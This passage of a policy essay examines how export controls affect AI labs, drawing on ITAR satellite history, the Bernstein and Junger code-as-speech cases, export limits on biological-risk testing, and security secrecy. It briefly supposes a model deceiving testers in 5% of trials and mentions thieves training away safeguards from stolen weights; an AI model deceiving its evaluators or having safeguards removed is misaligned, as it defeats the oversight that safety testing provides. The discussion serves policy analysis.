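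Estimates of lost sales vary widely. The government's 2007 study put them at $588 million a year for 2003–06. The manufacturers' trade association, which was lobbying for looser rules, put the cost at $20.8 billion between 1999 and 2009, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *U.S. Lost Thousands of Jobs, Billions of Dollars Because of Export Law*. That is roughly $2 billion a year, more than three times the government's figure. In the government's 2014 survey, companies estimated that they had lost between $988 million and $2 billion in total from 2009 to 2012.

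Hoffner disputes that the ITAR caused the fall in market share. The American share was already returning to its old level by 2009, and it reached 69% in 2013, while satellites were still under the ITAR. Satellite makers also record revenue in the year of launch, often at least three years after the sale. Many satellites counted in the good years of 1996–98 were therefore sold while the ITAR applied. The worst years followed the dot-com crash, which bankrupted several American space companies. The best-selling "ITAR-free" satellite also turned out to contain American parts whose suppliers hadn't obtained licences.

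The timing also weakens some early evidence against the controls. The Los Angeles Times' *Satellite-Export Curbs Hurting U.S. Makers, Study Says* reported that the American share fell by 30 percentage points in 2000. If that study counted revenue at launch, most of the satellites involved were probably sold before Congress changed the rules.

Hoffner seems right about market share. An industry official called the lost share "permanently lost" in Satellite Today's *Recovering from ITAR Possibly Tough for U.S. Satellite Industry* (2011), and two years later it had recovered. But the recovery doesn't prove the rules were harmless, because the American share might have been even higher without them. The surveys are better evidence of harm, even though they relied on companies' own estimates. Companies said foreign customers had asked them to leave American parts out of bids, and one respondent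 split itself into two subsidiaries to handle restricted sales.

The survey results on universities matter more for openness. Among universities that used the export control system, 28% had changed their research spending because of the controls, compared with 9% of companies. That 28% is only about 13 of 46 universities, but the difference is plausible, because a company can hire lawyers and apply for licences, while a professor with foreign students may just choose another subject.

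Congress let satellites be removed from the ITAR in 2014, provided the ban on sales to China stayed. A future control on AI could likewise give allies easy access while excluding China.

The comparison with AI fails in several ways. The ITAR covered every commercial satellite, but today's rules don't cover most AI models. A satellite buyer receives the satellite, while most of a lab's customers receive only a model's answers, so a control on weights needn't affect ordinary sales. However, a control on access to models could hurt an AI lab much faster than the ITAR hurt Hughes, because a business that uses Claude can switch to a Chinese open-weight model in days, while a satellite operator needs years to change supplier.

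### Is a model speech?

In the 1990s, the government treated encryption software as a munition because foreign armies and terrorists could use it to hide messages from American intelligence. President Clinton moved control of civilian encryption exports to the Commerce Department in 1996, but putting the source code on the internet still generally counted as an export. The rules also covered source code on a floppy disk, but not the same code printed in a book.

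Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, wrote an encryption program called Snuffle and asked the State Department whether he could publish it. The department told him he needed a licence for the program, a set of English instructions and his academic paper. After he sued, it dropped the licence requirement for the paper.

In *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999), a Ninth Circuit panel sided with Bernstein. The majority held that cryptographers use source code to express ideas, much as mathematicians use equations. The licence requirement was therefore a "prior restraint", a rule that makes people get permission before they speak, which American courts rarely allow. The judges objected especially that officials could refuse a licence whenever they thought an export might harm national security or foreign policy. Officials also had no firm deadline once a case went to the president, and no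 court could review their decision.

The ruling never became binding law. The full court agreed to rehear the case and withdrew the panel's opinion, and the government then loosened its rules, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*. In 2003 a judge found that Bernstein no longer had standing to sue. A government lawyer had already told the court that officials wouldn't enforce several parts of the new rules, according to *Crypto Case on Indefinite Hold* (Bernstein, 2003).

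Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, brought a similar case. The government let him export a printed textbook chapter containing encryption code but said he would need a licence for an electronic version that contained the software. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit also held that the First Amendment protects source code. But it said that national security can outweigh that protection, and sent the case back to a lower court to consider the new rules.

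These cases would help a lab most if the government tried to stop it from publishing a research paper. They would also help it defend publishing training code, which programmers write partly for each other. Publishing weights would be much harder to defend. Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, argues that weights work mainly as instructions to a machine. Even an expert can't read billions of numbers and learn what idea they express. Weights resemble object code, on which the *Bernstein* judges expressly gave no opinion.

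Others see more room for a free-speech claim. EFF, the digital rights group that represented Bernstein, applied the "code is speech" principle to the June order and argued that people need access to such tools to express themselves. Paradis (2024) thinks rules on language models raise urgent First Amendment questions, and TechFreedom's *Why the First Amendment Protects AI* (2026) argues that models' answers are protected speech.

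Rozenshtein's argument about weights is convincing, but it wouldn't settle a case about users. He accepts that a restriction on weights might violate people's rights if it stopped them from using a model at all. That exception could matter for an order like the one in June, which took two models away from everyone, but it would matter less for a rule that kept the weights secret and let the public use the chatbot.

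The judges' complaints about procedure may be the most useful part of *Bernstein* for AI labs. If BIS used a confidential letter with no end date to stop a lab from publishing training code, the lab could raise the same objections to wide discretion and the lack of a deadline. BIS would have a better chance in court if it published its criteria, set time limits and let a judge review its decisions.

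Encryption is also a poor guide to what controls on AI would achieve. Snuffle's source code took up fewer than four printed pages, so a programmer abroad could easily have rebuilt it from a description. Rebuilding a frontier model from a description would take a huge amount of computing power, so controls on weights are more likely to work. Encryption also mostly protects the people who use it, while a very capable model can help someone break into other people's computers. The government didn't argue in *Bernstein* that publication would cause direct and immediate harm to national security, but it probably would argue that about a model that writes working exploits.

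### Testing models for biological risk

The rules could also obstruct safety work, because a model's answers in a test for biological risk may be controlled information and many of the best experts are foreign. A licence to share the answers with them can take a month or more, and labs under commercial pressure try to finish their tests within weeks. Bloomfield and colleagues argue that labs must therefore choose between delaying a release, leaving foreign experts out of the tests, and risking a violation.

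The EAR cover, for example, unpublished information on producing Nipah virus, the 1918 influenza strain or ricin. The ITAR cover biological agents designed or modified for military use, such as weaponised anthrax. A Canadian tester in San Francisco might receive both kinds of information from the same model, and the lab might need decisions from two agencies before she could discuss the results with colleagues.

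Americans might hesitate as well. The EAR forbid them from providing any service they know "may assist or benefit" the development of biological weapons. A researcher who gets a model to explain how to modify a pathogen could reasonably worry that this rule applies. Bloomfield and colleagues think a good-faith safety test shouldn't count, but they want BIS to say so explicitly.

The problem looks smaller under the EAR than under the ITAR. The EAR require no licence for many transfers of biological technology to the 43 members of the Australia Group, which tries to prevent the spread of chemical and biological weapons. Those members include the home countries of most Western experts. The ITAR have exemptions for Canada, Britain and Australia, but these don't cover biological agents. The agencies that administer the two sets of rules can both approve repeated transfers over several years, so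 a lab that planned ahead could avoid some of the delay.

Bloomfield and colleagues give no example of a lab abandoning a test because of these rules. Their best evidence that the rules hinder labs is OpenAI's submission to the White House in October 2025, in which OpenAI called export controls a roadblock to safety testing and asked for a general authorisation covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear tests. OpenAI would benefit from lighter rules in any case, but it probably wouldn't have made such a narrow request if the rules caused no trouble.

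They also admit that export controls can encourage testing. A lab that may be liable when its public model gives a foreign user controlled information about a pathogen has a strong reason to test for this beforehand. They propose keeping that liability and adding an exemption for approved organisations, limited to experts from low-risk countries. Those organisations would screen their staff, keep records for the government and accept audits. This seems much better than the current rules, because it would let a British virologist help fix a dangerous model without giving everyone access to the controlled information.

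### When secrecy is the purpose

The rules are meant to make labs less open in some ways, so that model weights and training methods are harder to steal. Someone who steals a frontier model's weights gets the result of an enormous training run almost for free, and can then try to train away its safeguards. A stolen training method could save a rival lab years of failed experiments. Either theft could erase the lab's lead or help someone carry out an attack, and the lab couldn't undo it.

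Sharing information freely inside a lab makes such a theft easier. *AI #192* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes how friendly hackers got into Anthropic's Slack, its staff chat system, in October 2026 through weaknesses in other companies' software. If every researcher can search every channel, one stolen account can expose a lot of valuable research. A need-to-know rule would limit the damage by restricting what each account can reach.

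According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, Axios reported in November 2026 that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer thought their companies' most capable internal models could be safely released. The sources were anonymous, but their view goes against their employers' commercial interest, which makes it more credible. If they are right, publishing the weights of such a model would be reckless even if export law allowed it.

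Even justified secrecy prevents outsiders from checking a company's claims. John Ioannidis, who led the study of AI companies' papers, was an early critic of Theranos, a blood-testing company that had published almost no peer-reviewed research and turned out to be a fraud. If a lab could classify embarrassing test results, or cite export law to withhold them, it would be harder to hold to its safety promises.

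Security is a strong reason to keep weights and detailed training methods secret, but a fairly weak reason to withhold most safety findings. A lab can report that its model deceived testers in 5% of trials without helping anyone copy the model. A new jailbreak is a harder case because publishing it helps attackers until the lab has fixed it, but delaying publication by a few weeks should usually be enough.

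Secrecy is less useful once other labs catch up. Just Security argues that export controls can delay the spread of AI but can't determine who leads when developers around the world share and adapt open-weight models. If a Chinese lab publishes an equally capable model six months after an American one, controls on the American model delay access to that capability by six months. Software companies could use that time to fix many of the flaws that the new model can find.
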